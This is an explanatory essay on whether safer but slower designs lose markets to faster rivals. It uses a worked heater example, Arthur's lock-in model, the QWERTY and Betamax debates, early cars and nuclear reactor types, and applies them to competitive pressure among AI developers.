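# When slower but safer designs lose market share to faster rivals

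## What would count as a safer design losing to a faster one?

A safer product often takes longer to design, test and build than a careless one. While its makers are still testing, a rival can sell to the customers they hoped to win, and few buyers may be left by the time the safer product arrives. People have argued that careless designs win this way in nuclear reactors, cars, airliners and software, and they now make the same argument about artificial intelligence (AI).

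The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that an AI developer that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, although both would do better by holding back together. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a contest between the United States and China could become a race to the bottom on safety practices. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), however, cautions that competition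 does not always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the result.

These all describe a pressure. How often that pressure has caused safer designs to lose to faster ones, if it ever has, is a historical question. Answering it requires fixed definitions and a way to tell real cases from plausible stories.

### The terms, in one invented market

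In a hypothetical town of 1,000 households, each household will buy one gas heater this year, with 100 households buying each month from January. One firm rushes out a heater called the Dash on 1 January. Another spends four more months testing a shut-off valve and launches its heater, the Ward, on 1 May. For every 1,000 heaters in use, the Dash causes four fires a year and the Ward causes one.

The Ward is the *safer design*: it has a lower expected harm per unit of use than its rival, on evidence that someone can name. The four months are its *safety cost*, which in other cases may be money or lost performance, and which AI researchers often call the alignment tax. The 400 Dashes sold by the end of April are the Dash's *head start*. (A head start can also consist of experience, or simply of time.)

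On its own, a Dash is worth £100 to a buyer and a Ward £140. The extra £40 is the value of the lower risk to the buyer's own home. Both sell at the same price, and neither maker offers discounts. Each make burns its own kind of cartridge, and shops stock the cartridges that many people need, so each heater already in the town adds 20 pence to the value of owning another of the same make. This is a *network effect*, which means a product is worth more to each user because others use it. Network effects are one form of *increasing returns*, in which a design becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Learning is another, since makers tend to improve a product, or make it more cheaply, as they produce more of it.

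On 1 May, a buyer who judges the heaters by the shops as they are that day values a Dash at £180 (£100 plus 400 times 20 pence) and a Ward at £140. The buyer chooses the Dash, which makes it slightly more valuable to the next buyer, and this repeats until all 600 remaining households have bought one. Every household then owns a Dash worth £300. Had they all bought Wards, each would own a heater worth £340, but a household that now switches alone gets a Ward worth only £140. This is *lock-in*, the state in which no single adopter gains by switching even if all would gain by switching together. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the standard formal treatment.

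If the Ward comes out on 1 February instead, only 100 Dashes are in use, a Dash is worth £120, and every later buyer chooses the Ward. The break-even delay is two months, because 200 heaters at 20 pence each cancel the Ward's £40 advantage. With the same heaters and the same buyers, the launch date determines which heater wins. Economists call this *path dependence*, meaning that the outcome depends on the order of early events as well as the merits of the options. In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Puffert describes it as history having "an enduring influence".

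Whether the town should regret its Dashes depends on two more quantities. A *switching cost* is what a user must spend or give up to change designs. If it is £25 per household, a move by the whole town still leaves everyone £15 better off. If it is £60, each household loses £20 by moving, and from their point of view they are right to stay put. But suppose each fire also does £2,000 of damage to nearby shops whose owners bought no heater. Over a ten-year life the Ward prevents 0.03 fires per heater, which saves those shops £60. Harm or benefit that falls on people other than the buyer and seller is an *externality*. When this one is counted, the town gains £40 per heater by switching, even at the higher switching cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise treats much of the harm from AI as a market failure. Its example is non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victims suffer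 harms that the system's developer does not.

### Four tests for a real case

To count as a safer design losing to a faster one, a case should pass four tests:

1. The losing design was safer, on evidence available then or since.
2. It arrived later, or developed more slowly.
3. The rival took its market.
4. Timing was a main cause, rather than price or performance.

The heater town passes all four because its numbers are made up. Real markets are harder to judge. The two best-known stories of a better product losing aren't about safety, but they show where such claims tend to fail.

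In the first story, Sony's Betamax video recorder appears to have lost to JVC's VHS on performance. The popular version is that Betamax was better and lost because VHS got ahead, but the economists Liebowitz and Margolis reviewed the record in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* and found something close to the reverse. Sony put Betamax on sale in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. RCA began selling VHS machines there in the summer of 1977, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Apart from the way the tape threaded, the main technical difference was the size of the cassette. The larger VHS cassette held more tape, so when Betamax reached two hours, VHS reached four, and many buyers wanted to record a whole film or football game.

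Playing time may not be the whole explanation, though. Puffert also cites Michael Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others backing it. On that reading, playing time helped VHS gain its early lead, and increasing returns then enlarged it. Such mixed causes are probably normal, which is why the fourth test requires *a* main cause rather than the only one.

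The second story, about the QWERTY keyboard, has trouble with the first test. The economic historian Paul David repeated a claim that typists who switched to the rival Dvorak layout would recover the cost of retraining within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis traced the evidence for Dvorak's large advantage to dubious experiments. Puffert reports that they also cited ergonomic studies that put the gain at 2 to 6 per cent at most. Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics, estimates about 10 per cent. Since specialists differ this much about typing speed, which anyone can measure with a stopwatch, we should expect disputes about rare accidents too.

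The words "then or since" in the first test cover two different situations. Liebowitz and Margolis sort path dependence into three degrees. In the first degree, early events mattered but did no harm. In the second, the choice proves worse, but nobody could have known it at the time. In the third, somebody knew or could have found out, and people still did not take a feasible path to the better result. Only the third degree, in their view, is a market failure, and they doubt that it happens often. If engineers discovered the merit of the Ward's valve ten winters later, the town's mistake would be of the second degree. It would be of the third if the test results already existed in May and some workable arrangement could have persuaded the households to choose the Ward.

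Puffert objects that requiring a feasible remedy is useful for judging government policy but too narrow for understanding history, because an error that nobody could have avoided can still be large. That objection seems right for safety, since people whose homes burn are no better off if the mistake was excusable. Both avoidable and unavoidable errors therefore count, but they call for different responses. Better foresight or more trials would address the unavoidable ones, and better coordination would address the avoidable ones.

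The fourth test excludes some real losses for safety. If the Ward's valve added £50 to its price, it might lose even if both heaters launched on the same day. Buyers would be refusing to pay for safety, and an earlier launch would not have helped. Telling such losses apart from those caused by delay requires knowing what would have happened if the safer design had arrived sooner and nothing else had changed. Historians can answer that only indirectly, for instance by studying places where the same designs arrived in a different order.

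Cases where the safer design wins are also hard to classify. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on product quality, and argues that fierce competition should therefore encourage safety spending for many types of accident. A valve that prevents fires may also stop the heater from cutting out on cold nights. If the Ward sells well, buyers may have chosen it for reliable heat rather than safety.

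### Four ways a contest can end

Competition between a safer design and a faster one can end in several ways. In *displacement*, the maker of the safer design still offers it, but customers go to the faster rival. In *abandonment*, the maker drops the safety feature or the delay to keep pace. The safer design may also win, or rivals may copy its safety feature, in which case the idea succeeds whether or not the firm that had it first does.

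Most warnings about AI concern abandonment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, which puts pressure on the others to match the cut. In February 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks (Anthropic, 2026). In it, Anthropic argues that even a careful developer might decline to pause alone, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen, and it kept both the argument and the qualification in a later version.

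In the hopeful case, rivals copy the safer design. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls this a "race to the top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. If one company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, companies start to compete on safety. Amodei is an interested party, and he argues in the same essay that the risks now also require slower growth in what AI models can do.

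Rivals might copy the valve even without goodwill. The Ward's maker could publish its valve drawings for anyone to use for free, which is an *open release*. In AI, the equivalent may be open code or downloadable model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The town council could require a valve on every heater, a *common rule* that binds all competitors. Or landlords could make the Ward the *default*, fitting it unless a tenant asked for something else.

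A market share cannot tell these outcomes apart. Here are four versions of the heater town after all 1,000 households have bought:

| Outcome | What happens | Share held by the Ward's maker | Fires a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | The Ward launches in May | 0% | 4 |
| Abandonment | Its maker drops the valve, launches in January and by luck catches the early buyers | 100% | 4 |
| Copying | The Ward launches in May, and the Dash's maker fits the same valve to every Dash, old and new | 0% | 1 |
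| The safer design wins | The Ward launches in February | 90% | 1.3 |

The careful firm sells no heaters in the town with the fewest fires and every heater in one of the towns with the most, so its sales alone don't show whether the safer design lost. Determining that requires knowing what each maker was selling at each date and whether those products still had the safety feature.

### Why the historical record misleads

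Even careful case studies can't show how often safer designs lose, because writers don't choose cases at random. A better product that lost makes a good story, while a safer product that won soon becomes the ordinary one, and few people remember there was a contest. Suppose safer designs won 70 of 100 contests and lost 30, and writers covered half of the losses but only a tenth of the wins. The literature would contain 15 losses and 7 wins, and a reader would conclude that safer designs lose about two times in three.

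Collected cases can also understate how often safer designs lose. When a firm drops a safety feature before launch, there is no safer product to compare, so abandonment in particular may go uncounted. The cases can show that a mechanism exists and how it works, but they are poor evidence of how often it operates.

Hindsight also affects how people describe these decisions. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) that people tend to call a decision visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly, even where the behaviour was essentially the same and chance made much of the difference. People would call a firm bold for shipping early and thriving, but would cite the same launch date as proof of carelessness if an early accident had ruined the firm.

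A losing design also produces too little evidence to correct a mistaken view of its safety. Suppose 50 households buy a Ward in spite of the cartridges. At its true rate, they should expect one fire in twenty years. If by bad luck a fire breaks out in the first year, the Ward's apparent rate is 20 per 1,000, five times the Dash's true rate. Buyers stay away, no more Wards come into use, and nothing corrects the mistake. A misleadingly good start would correct itself, because people would keep buying Wards and see more of their fires. Denrell and March (2001) named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. Denrell later extended the theory in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* to cases where people try the option that looks worse less often, rather than avoiding it entirely.

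Robin Cowan's thesis *Backing the Wrong Horse*, which takes light water nuclear reactors as its case study, models a central authority that picks one technology to use in each period, where each use improves the technology. The authority does better on average than a free market, but an inferior technology can still take over. In Cowan's simulations, stronger learning effects brought earlier lock-in and a higher chance of locking in the wrong technology. Because designs improve with use, historians often have to compare a mature design that has had decades of improvements with a rival that barely left the prototype stage, and any claim about how safe the rival would have become is partly a guess.

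There can also be little data on the winner's safety while buyers are choosing. By the end of April, the town's Dashes have run for a combined total of about 67 heater-years. At four fires per 1,000 heater-years, the chance that none has caught fire is roughly three in four, so a buyer who says on 1 May that the Dash has a clean record would probably be correct.

Testing AI models before release does not fill this gap well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot yet provide the numerical assurances of reliability often required in mature safety-critical industries, and that models sometimes perform worse in tests than in other settings. It also describes a study in which researchers further trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but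 their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. A customer comparing scores would therefore have had little reason to prefer the safer model.

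## How can a head start lock in the worse design?

In the heater town, every household had the same tastes, so the launch date alone decided which heater won. Real buyers want different things and arrive in no fixed order. Some will still prefer the latecomer, so an early lead may not last. The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out when it does. His well-known article came out in 1989, but the core of the model is already in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983).

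### A lead that wanders until it sticks

Two designs, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Half the buyers, whom Arthur calls R, naturally prefer A. The other half, whom he calls S, prefer B. Each buyer needs a replacement on the day an old machine dies, so nobody can wait. The buyer takes whichever design pays more on that day and keeps it. Each payoff has a fixed part and a part that rises with the number of people who have already chosen the design:

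| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-buyer | aR + r × nA | bR + r × nB |
| S-buyer | aS + s × nA | bS + s × nB |

Here nA and nB are the numbers of past adoptions of A and B. The fixed terms (aR, bR, aS and bS) are each design's value to each kind of buyer, apart from past adoptions, with aR larger than bR and bS larger than aS. Each past adoption of a design adds r to its value for an R-buyer and s to its value for an S-buyer.

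While the two designs are close, R-buyers choose A and S-buyers choose B. An R-buyer defects to B when bR + r × nB exceeds aR + r × nA, which rearranges to:

nB − nA > (aR − bR) / r

The left side is B's lead. The right side is the R-buyer's own taste for A, measured in adoptions. By the same steps, an S-buyer defects to A when:

nA − nB > (bS − aS) / s

These two limits are the barriers. Arthur imagines an observer who knows everything about the market except when each old machine will fail. To that observer, each new buyer is equally likely to be an R or an S, so between the barriers the gap in adoptions moves up or down by one at random with each purchase. Past either barrier, both kinds of buyer choose the leader and the gap can only widen. Mathematicians call such barriers absorbing, and a random walk between two of them is certain to hit one eventually.

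In an invented example, A is the hasty design and B the safer one, and each past adoption of a design adds 1 to its value for every buyer (r = s = 1). R-buyers value A at 10 (aR) and B at 6 (bR), while S-buyers value A at 4 (aS) and B at 10 (bS). The next buyer is equally likely to be either type, so B is worth 8 on average and A 7. If buyers who are exactly torn follow the leader, B captures the whole market once it leads by 4, and A captures it once it leads by 6. The lead moves like a fair coin-toss walk, in which the chance of reaching one barrier first is the distance to the other barrier divided by the distance between the two. From a level start, A therefore wins with probability 4/10, or in general s(aR − bR) / [s(aR − bR) + r(bS − aS)]. The better design wins more often, but the worse one still takes the whole market in four runs out of ten. The contest lasts 24 purchases on average.

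If A has a head start of three sales, the walk begins three steps nearer A's barrier, and A's chance of winning rises from 40 to 70 per cent. With a head start of six, A has already won before B goes on sale.

Arthur contrasts this with designs that become less attractive as more people use them, such as hydroelectric power, where the good dam sites run out. There the barriers push the walk back towards the middle, both designs survive, and early luck eventually stops affecting the market shares. A small tax or subsidy also continues to affect what people choose. Under increasing returns, it stops having any effect once the walk has crossed a barrier, because the gap it would have to close grows with every sale. In the heater town, a discount of just over £40 would have won the Ward its first customer on 1 May. A month later, after another 100 Dash sales, the discount would have had to be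 £60.

Arthur gives several limits to this result. If the benefits of past adoption level off at different heights for the two designs, the barriers may recede faster than the walk can reach them, and the designs can share the market. Spinning mules and ring frames shared cotton manufacturing into the 1920s because mills had access to different grades of cotton. If the number of buyers is finite, they may also run out before the walk reaches a barrier.

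### How large a lead can a safer design overcome?

To apply the model to safety, we have to separate what a design is worth from what its buyer notices. Suppose the safer design is worth v more per use than its rival, counting harm to everyone. Buyers feel only a share q of that, because some of the harm falls on other people or because they underrate it. Each past adoption adds r, and the rival leads by h adoptions. If buyers are otherwise alike, the latecomer wins the next one only if

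qv > rh.

With illustrative values of v = 20 and r = 1, a lead of 20 blocks the safer design if buyers feel the whole benefit (q = 1). If they feel a quarter of it (q = 0.25), a lead of 5 is enough. Each sale shifts the lead toward the design that wins it, so the design that wins the first sale after the launch also wins the rest.

Leads between 5 and 20 are where the damage happens. At a lead of 5, each later buyer who takes the rival gives up a benefit of 20 in exchange for 5 from past adoptions, a net loss of 15. That loss shrinks as the lead grows, and at 20 it is gone: the rival's accumulated advantages now outweigh its extra danger. (This assumes that the two designs improve at the same rate, and that early buyers gain nothing from later ones. If they do gain, as in the heater town, a joint move can pay even from a longer lead.)

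The same formula applies to the heater town. On 1 May the Dash led by 400, which was worth £80 to a buyer. Of the Ward's £100 advantage (v), households felt £40 and nearby shops would have gained the other £60, so q was 0.4. If households had been required to pay for the damage their heaters did to the shops, the Ward would have won its first customer in May by £100 to £80, and every customer after that. The longest delay it could overcome would have risen from two months to five, so the rule could have helped the Ward as much as three extra months of development time.

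The remaining term, r, depends partly on engineering. If the Ward ran on the same cartridges as the Dash, the Dashes already in the town would make a Ward more attractive too, and the Dash would gain no advantage from its lead.

### Where the advantage of being ahead comes from

Arthur's r combines several mechanisms, and they do not all lock in the same people. One is *learning by doing*, which improves the product itself. The leader may even become safer, which shrinks v as well as raising rh. This is why historians of nuclear power care so much about how quickly reactor builders learned.

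Learning can lock a user into a worse technology even when other users' choices have no effect. *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology* (Jovanovic and Nyarko, 1996) models a single user who becomes more productive with a technology by using it. Switching to a better one loses some of that expertise, and more of it is lost when the technological leap is bigger. A user who expects a large drop in output may therefore stay with the old technology. This is a problem for safety because a design that removes a hazard at its root is likely to be a bigger leap than one that adds a guard to the existing machine.

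*Network effects* make a design more useful to each user as others adopt it. In Puffert's example, a railway gains more from a track gauge when more of its connecting lines use it. With *complementary products*, other users matter less directly. A household with a video recorder has little reason to care which machines its neighbours own, except that shops stock films for the machines that many people have.

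*Switching costs* mainly hold people who have already bought. Farrell and Klemperer's (2006) survey describes how switching costs and network effects bind customers to vendors when products are incompatible. A household buying its first heater has nothing to switch from, so in a fast-growing market a safer latecomer can compete for new customers without winning over existing ones. It cannot easily do this against a network effect. This difference will matter for AI models, where many customers are still choosing for the first time.

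Spulber argues in *Unlocking Technology* that lock-in is rare. He says that network effects are confined at most to information and communications technology and some electronics, that firms in those industries have developed ways to make their products work together, and that consumers can also coordinate. If he is right about networks, anyone claiming that a reactor or a car shut out a safer alternative will usually have to point to learning, complementary products or switching costs instead.

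### Why users can stay put when all would rather move

In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) asked whether the benefits of a common standard could trap an industry in an inferior one. They found that this cannot happen if the firms have identical preferences and complete information. Once every other firm has moved to the better standard, the last firm will follow. The second-to-last firm knows this, so it will move too, and so on back to the first firm, which can safely begin.

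Firms that would all gain from switching designs may still not switch if they are unsure what the others want. Suppose two firms would each gain 10 by switching together, but a firm that switches alone loses 30. Both want to switch, but each puts the chance that the other does at 60 per cent. Going first has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30, or −6, so both wait. A firm would go first only if it were more than 75 per cent sure. Farrell and Saloner call this excess inertia and discuss how far communication can solve it. The two firms in this example could solve it by telling each other that they want to switch, but this would be harder for thousands of households.

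Doubts about a safer design make this worse. A firm may be unsure whether its rival believes the test results, as well as whether the rival would bear the cost of changing. Publishing convincing evidence can therefore help even when every firm already privately accepts the case for the safer design, because each learns that the others probably accept it too.

### Why an untried design cannot prove itself

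So far the buyers have known what each design is worth, but they often don't know the worth of a new safety feature and can find out only if somebody uses it. Economists study this as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. *Strategies in the multi-armed bandit*, by Hudja and Woods, describes a version in which a gambler repeatedly chooses between machines with unknown payouts, weighing the best immediate prospect against the chance to learn about the others.

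Robin Cowan applied the idea to competing technologies. As Liebowitz and Margolis summarise his 1991 article, each trial of a technology improves it and reduces uncertainty about how good it is. Both effects favour whatever people are already using. The previous section described how an early accident can put buyers off a good design for ever, but a good design can fail even without bad luck if buyers start out slightly pessimistic about it.

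Suppose everyone knows that the Dash causes 4 fires a year per 1,000 heaters. Engineers think the new Ward has a 40 per cent chance of causing 1 and a 60 per cent chance of causing 8 because of some hidden flaw. Its expected rate is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 8 = 5.2, so a cautious buyer picks the Dash. If every buyer reasons like this, nobody ever learns whether the Ward is safer.

A planner who cared about all buyers would see it differently. Trying 1,000 Wards for a year would cause an expected 1.2 extra fires and would nearly settle which kind of heater the Ward is. If it is the good kind, which has a 40 per cent chance, each later batch of 1,000 would have 3 fewer fires a year, or an expected 1.2 fewer. One later batch would therefore offset the trial's expected extra fires within a year, and any further batches would be a net gain. But the households in the trial would bear the risk, while later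 buyers would get most of the benefit.

*Be My Guinea Pig* reports a laboratory version of this problem. In each of two periods, two players choose between a risky option and a "safe" one, which to economists means only that its return is known. A player who chooses the safe option in the first period learns about the risky one only if the other player tries it, so each would prefer that the other go first. The "safe" option in this sense may well be the more dangerous design, since its return may be known only because people have used it for longer.

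Because accidents are rare, it takes a long trial to show that the Ward is safer than the Dash. Even if no Ward ever caught fire, its makers would need about 750 heater-years of use to rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was as dangerous as the Dash, and it can't accumulate that much use if nobody buys it.

### The keyboard that started the argument

So a head start can lock in a worse design. Researchers have long disagreed about whether this has happened in real markets, and most of the debate has been about typewriters.

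David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the QWERTY layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The type struck the paper from underneath, where the typist couldn't see it, so if two typebars jammed, the machine could print the same letter repeatedly until the typist lifted the carriage to look. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines.

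That lead was small, and rivals soon appeared that had no typebars to jam. Some of them used an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that could spell over 70 per cent of English words. Touch typing then arrived in the late 1880s, and its teachers adapted it to Remington's keyboard from the beginning. Employers now wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had. David stresses that it was becoming cheaper for manufacturers to change their keyboards and more expensive for typists to retrain. So between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option. In David's view the industry had standardised too early "on the wrong system".

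The evidence that QWERTY is the worse design came largely from a wartime US Navy experiment with the later Dvorak layout, and it has not held up well. In a post archived on Yarchive, the economist Stephen Margolis explains that the two groups of typists weren't comparable and that the Navy measured them differently. It took the Dvorak group's speed on the first and last days of training, but averaged the QWERTY group's speed over the first four and last four days. Averaging understates the gain of typists who are improving, so the method favored Dvorak. August Dvorak apparently helped oversee the research, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

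The article *Dvorak keyboard layout* describes a more careful trial that Earle Strong ran in 1956 for the US government's General Services Administration. Strong's typists needed about 100 hours of Dvorak training just to regain their old speed. He then trained them further alongside a matched group of QWERTY typists and found no advantage for Dvorak. Dvorak's supporters dispute this result too, and accuse Margolis and his co-author Stan Liebowitz of leaving out relevant facts about Strong. Liebowitz and Margolis conclude in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative".

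The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey asked David why, if a better keyboard exists, an insurance company with 3,000 typists has not found it profitable to adopt it. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called this test circular because it amounts to arguing that markets cannot fail since they would correct any failure. His 1985 article answers the question more directly, arguing that employers have little reason to pay for retraining because typists can take their skills elsewhere. But that is hard to reconcile with the Navy's claim that retraining paid for itself within ten days, since an employer who recovered the cost that fast would hardly worry about typists leaving next year. Either the gain was much smaller than the Navy claimed or some other, much larger obstacle discouraged employers, and the trials suggest that the gain was smaller.

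### Two leaders that lost

Betamax lost to VHS despite a lead of almost two years in the United States, which suggests that head starts are less powerful than the simplest version of the model implies. Liebowitz and Margolis report that VHS was outselling Betamax there by more than two to one by the middle of 1979. Betamax's share of world sales was down to 12 per cent by 1983, and every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS by 1984. Price explains little of this, since Zenith had cut its Betamax machine to $996 to match RCA's $1,000. Picture quality also explains little, since VHS won two of four reviews in *Consumer Reports*, Betamax won one and the other found no difference.

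VHS offered longer playing time, and buyers felt the full advantage. Anyone whose tape ran out before the end of a film could see the difference. Safety is rarely as easy to notice, since a household can own a dangerous heater for ten years and never have a fire. The Betamax story therefore shows that a latecomer can overcome a two-year lead when q is close to 1, but it is weaker evidence about a latecomer whose advantage most buyers will never notice.

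Steam cars are a second case, and one of Arthur's own examples. He suggested that petrol cars gained a small, temporary lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, and that steam might have proved as good with equal development. Foreman-Peck, in *‘Technological Lock-in’ and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, found that steam was ahead in the United States in 1900, when manufacturers built 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric ones and 936 with internal combustion engines. In 1904, all but 300 of the 21,692 cars they built had internal combustion engines. Ford did not begin large-batch production of the Model T until 1908, so economies of scale came too late to explain the switch. Foreman-Peck credits the rapid improvement of the internal combustion engine. In French road races, average speeds rose from about 12 miles an hour in 1895 to 31 in 1900.

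That is strong evidence against a lock-in through American sales, but weaker evidence against increasing returns in general, because while steam led in America, French makers were gaining experience with the petrol engine. Most of them had chosen it from the start and had been learning from it for years.

Experiments have not supported the theory either. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), looked in the laboratory for markets that stuck with an inferior product and found none. They think the danger exists mostly "in the minds of theorists" and seldom affects real markets.

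### Could the better design's owner buy its way in?

Liebowitz and Margolis also object to the theory itself. In Arthur's model, nobody owns the designs or sets their prices. Real designs usually have owners, and an owner who knows that a design will be worth more once many people use it can subsidise the first users and recover the money later. They compare this to a landowner who offers cheap leases to the first firms in a new district because later firms will pay more to be near them. On their account, a worse design stays locked in only if someone knows enough to see the mistake but fails to profit from correcting it.

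Such a correction can be cheap in the heater town. On 1 May the Ward's maker must offer the first customer a discount of just over £40. Each sale reduces the next discount by 20 pence, so none is necessary after 200 sales. The discounts total about £4,000, or less than £7 for each of the 600 heaters still to be sold. If the Dash's maker failed to respond, all the remaining customers would buy the Ward.

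A sensible rival would respond, though, and the Ward's maker would be at a disadvantage in a price war. Each Ward spares the shops £60 of damage, but the maker cannot recover that from customers because they will not pay for it. The owner of a superior design can in principle outbid an inferior rival if all the benefits go to buyers, as with a better keyboard, but cannot count on doing so if the design protects other people.

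Perhaps the shops would pay for the discounts instead. If the last 600 households bought Wards rather than Dashes, the shops would save £36,000 over ten years, nine times what the discounts cost. Liebowitz and Margolis expect people with that much to gain to find an arrangement. But each shopkeeper would prefer the others to contribute. The shopkeepers can at least see the heaters next door, while people who will be harmed by a future accident seldom know it beforehand.

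### Which degree must a safety case meet?

Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees of path dependence (harmless, harmful but unforeseeable, and harmful and avoidable) grew out of this dispute. They accept that the first two are common and say nobody has convincingly documented the third.

David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, rejects this division into degrees. To him, a process is path dependent if its outcome depends on its own history, and the degrees confuse this with the separate question of whether the outcome is bad. He also thinks the third degree is rare by definition. It requires that people would still gain from switching after paying every cost of negotiating and carrying out the switch, and rational people would not stay in that position for long. The scheme doesn't count those costs as losses, although an earlier choice may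 have created them.

An article reprinted by the Independent Institute argues that retraining a QWERTY typist is not worth the cost, and concludes that the QWERTY keyboard is efficient. The first claim can be true without the second, because a standard that would be wasteful to leave now may have been a poor choice when it was adopted.

David's argument is stronger here than on typing speeds. He advises governments to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and to improve the information on which people choose. That is nearly the opposite of picking winners, which his critics assume he wants. For safety, it would mean delaying an irreversible commitment until the test results are in, and paying for trials that no single buyer would volunteer for.

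In his 1999 paper David also sets out what a historian has to prove. At some point more than one path must have been feasible, each stable enough that the market would not soon have drifted back to the other. The market must have settled on one without anyone giving much weight to the consequences that interest us now. To prove a market failure as well, the historian must show that increasing returns kept prices from guiding people to the better path.

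A claim that a safer design lost because of a head start must therefore meet at least the second degree, meaning that people are worse off than they would have been on another feasible path, even if nobody could have known it at the time. The first degree is not enough, because if the two designs were equally safe, the order in which they arrived did no harm. A claim that buyers, firms or governments should have prevented the loss must meet the third degree, which requires evidence that was available at the time and a workable remedy.

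Liebowitz and Margolis think the third degree is rare mainly because those who would gain from a better path will pay to reach it. That argument holds well for video recorders, where the buyer gains, but less well where the harm falls on outsiders, who may be numerous, unorganised or still unaware of the risk. In the heater town, a council that had the test results in May could have charged each buyer for the expected damage to the shops, £80 for a Dash and £20 for a Ward, and the Ward would have won from its first day on sale.

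## Did light water reactors shut out safer reactors?

Most of the world's nuclear electricity comes from light water reactors, which the US Navy first developed for submarines. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) argues that this military start decided which design won the civilian market. By the time other designs were ready for sale, light water was entrenched, although many engineers thought it inferior and some thought the losing designs were safer.

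### Three kinds of reactor

A reactor splits uranium atoms with neutrons. Each split releases heat and more neutrons. The neutrons split more atoms, and the heat makes steam to drive a turbine. Besides fuel, most reactors need a *moderator*, which slows the neutrons so that they split uranium more readily, and a *coolant*, which carries the heat away.

A light water reactor uses ordinary water both to cool the fuel and to slow the neutrons. In a pressurised water reactor (PWR), high pressure keeps the water from boiling. In a boiling water reactor (BWR), the water boils beside the fuel. Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen that absorbs fewer neutrons. According to the National Research Council's *Assessment of Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies* (1992), heavy water reactors can therefore run on natural uranium, while light water reactors need enriched fuel. The main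 heavy water design is Canada's Candu. Britain built two generations of gas graphite reactors, first the Magnox and then the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR).

| | Light water | Heavy water (Candu) | Gas graphite (Magnox, AGR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Ordinary water | Heavy water | Graphite |
| Coolant | The same water | Heavy water, in separate tubes | Carbon dioxide |
| Fuel | Enriched uranium | Natural uranium | Natural (Magnox) or enriched (AGR) |
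| What holds the pressure | One steel vessel | Hundreds of tubes | A steel vessel at first, later concrete held tight by steel cables |

The safety argument for the losing designs starts from the fact that a reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. The fragments of split atoms continue to decay, at first releasing heat at about 6 per cent of the reactor's full power. If nothing removes that heat, the fuel can melt.

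A core with a low *power density* produces less heat per cubic metre, so it warms up more slowly. Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone* puts the power density of a modern Chinese gas-cooled reactor at about a thirtieth of a PWR's. If the two cores stored heat equally well and none escaped, a temperature rise that took two minutes in the PWR would take an hour in the gas-cooled reactor. The losing designs also have more material to absorb heat. A gas graphite core contains a large mass of graphite, and a Candu's fuel tubes run through a tank of cool heavy water.

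A broken pipe is a particular danger in a PWR because the hot water flashes into steam as the pressure drops, and steam cools fuel much less well. A gas coolant can't change phase in this way. A light water reactor also depends on one large steel vessel not bursting, whereas a single tube in a Candu, or a single cable around a concrete vessel, can fail while the rest hold.

Light water reactors have their own advantage, though. The chain reaction stops if they lose their water, because the water is also the moderator. In a Candu, the moderator sits in a separate tank, and the reaction speeds up slightly if the coolant boils, which is one reason the design needs fast shutdown systems. The Chernobyl reactor, which combined a graphite moderator with water coolant, had a much worse form of the same weakness.

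### From the submarine to the power station

Diesel submarines need air for their engines, and after the Second World War the US Navy wanted a submarine that could stay submerged. Hyman Rickover, who ran the nuclear programme, chose pressurised light water before some of the studies of alternatives were complete. It suited a submarine because a small core could produce a lot of power, but that high power density also leaves little time to act when cooling fails. John Lindberg writes in Nuclear Engineering International that the navy also tried a sodium-cooled reactor in the submarine *Seawolf*, but it was less reliable.

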